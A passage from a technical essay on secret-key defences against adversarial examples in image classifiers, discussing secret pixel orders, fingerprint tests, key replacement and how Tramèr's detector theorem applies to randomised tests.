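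Taran and colleagues require a random key that does not depend on the training data, so nobody can learn it from the data. MagNet's trained autoencoders lacked this protection. Taran and colleagues also want a separate key for every classifier, such as one for each self-driving car.

A key that sets the pixel order of a 28-by-28 image has 784! possible values, or about 2^6,400. But Taran and colleagues warn that an attacker who sees the rearranged images can easily discover the key. Two images would be enough, because with 256 grey levels the attacker can give every pixel a different pair of levels across the two images, then find where each pair ends up in the rearranged images. Taran and colleagues therefore assume that the system runs on protected servers or chips and that the attacker sees only its final output.

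Their attacker knows the architecture and has the training data but not the trained weights, so this is not the partial-whitebox setting. The weights would probably help, because an attacker could use them to test a guessed pixel order on labeled images, swap a few pixels, and keep the change if the classifier became more accurate.

The secret order also makes ordinary images harder to classify. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this loss of accuracy by adding up the outputs of several classifiers, each with its own key. They also tested another transformation, which breaks an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and reverses the sign of a secret selection of them. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each system mislabeled.

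| System | Ordinary images | Carlini-Wagner, L2 | Carlini-Wagner, L0 | Carlini-Wagner, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, no key | 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One classifier, secret pixel order | 47.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| 25 classifiers, secret pixel orders | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| 15 classifiers, secret sign changes | 19.2 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 20.9 |

The last system was slightly more accurate than the classifier without a key, and the attacks hardly affected it. But the attacks appear to target the classifier without a key, so the other rows show only that the adversarial examples transferred poorly. Taran and colleagues report no attack designed for the keyed classifiers. An attacker who knows the method could train several keyed classifiers with random keys and look for an image that fools them all, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders.

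Later researchers considered stronger attackers. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) keeps only the key secret in its white-box setting and claims that nobody can extract the key from the model or the training data. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence. It also cites research that found cryptographic principles alone don't protect a classifier from efficient attacks. The paper's own defence did well on ImageNet against a range of attacks, including adaptive ones, but its designers ran those tests themselves.

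### Replacing a lost secret

Someone who loses an encryption key can generate another almost immediately. Replacing fingerprints or a secret pixel order takes much longer, because the defender has to retrain the model to fit the new secret. Retraining may be acceptable for a small image classifier but not for a model that took months to train. A company that has to retrain also can't keep running a published model unchanged.

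Fisher and colleagues' bank is much easier to replace. They record the activations for a set of images once and can then build new fingerprints from them without running the model again. But a new test helps only if it rejects the images that passed the old one. Training new autoencoders for MagNet would also have been easy, but the attacker's images would probably have passed those.

Defenders face a trade-off because the tests that are easiest to replace are often also the easiest to imitate. They also have to notice that a secret has leaked before they can replace it.

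### What Tramèr's theorem leaves open

Tramèr's theorem, which turns a detector robust up to ε into a classifier robust up to ε/2, limits what a test can plausibly achieve against a full white-box attacker. Suppose the detector labels an original image x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Given an image x̂ within ε/2 of x, the classifier finds the right label in two steps:

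1. If the detector accepts x̂, output the detector's label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label that image correctly too.

Tramèr applied the theorem to published results, including those for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. If their CIFAR-10 results held against every possible attack, the detector would have an accuracy of at least 81% for changes of up to 20/255 per pixel. The theorem would then imply that a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255 exists, while the best classifier Tramèr tested reached 59% at that size. More likely, stronger attacks would evade the detector.

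A secret test makes a weaker claim, because the attacker has to choose an image without knowing the test. Let S(x′, T) be 1 if the altered image x′ fools the model and passes test T, and 0 otherwise. A full white-box attacker can reach a success rate of

E_T[max over x′ of S(x′, T)],

while an attacker who knows only how the defender draws T can reach at most

max over x′ of E_T[S(x′, T)].

The second number is never larger than the first and may be much smaller. With the 3,000 candidates in the first row of the earlier table, the first number is 95% and the second is 0.1%.

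Tramèr doesn't discuss secret tests and leaves open whether randomness at test time can make models more robust, but a small change to the proof covers a test drawn at random. Suppose an ordinary image passes with the right label at least 99% of the time, and no altered version within ε passes with a wrong label more than 0.1% of the time. Given an image x̂ altered by at most ε/2, a classifier could search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for the image and label that the random tests accept most often. The search includes the original image, which scores at least 99% with its true label, and no wrong label scores above 0.1%, so the classifier gives the right answer. A random test that altered images can't reliably pass with a wrong label would therefore imply the same kind of breakthrough in classification as a robust public test.

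We can therefore expect some altered images to pass many of the possible tests. A secret test can still protect the system if the attacker can't find these images. Neither version of the proof rules out this protection, because both construct a classifier with unlimited computing power, which no real attacker has.
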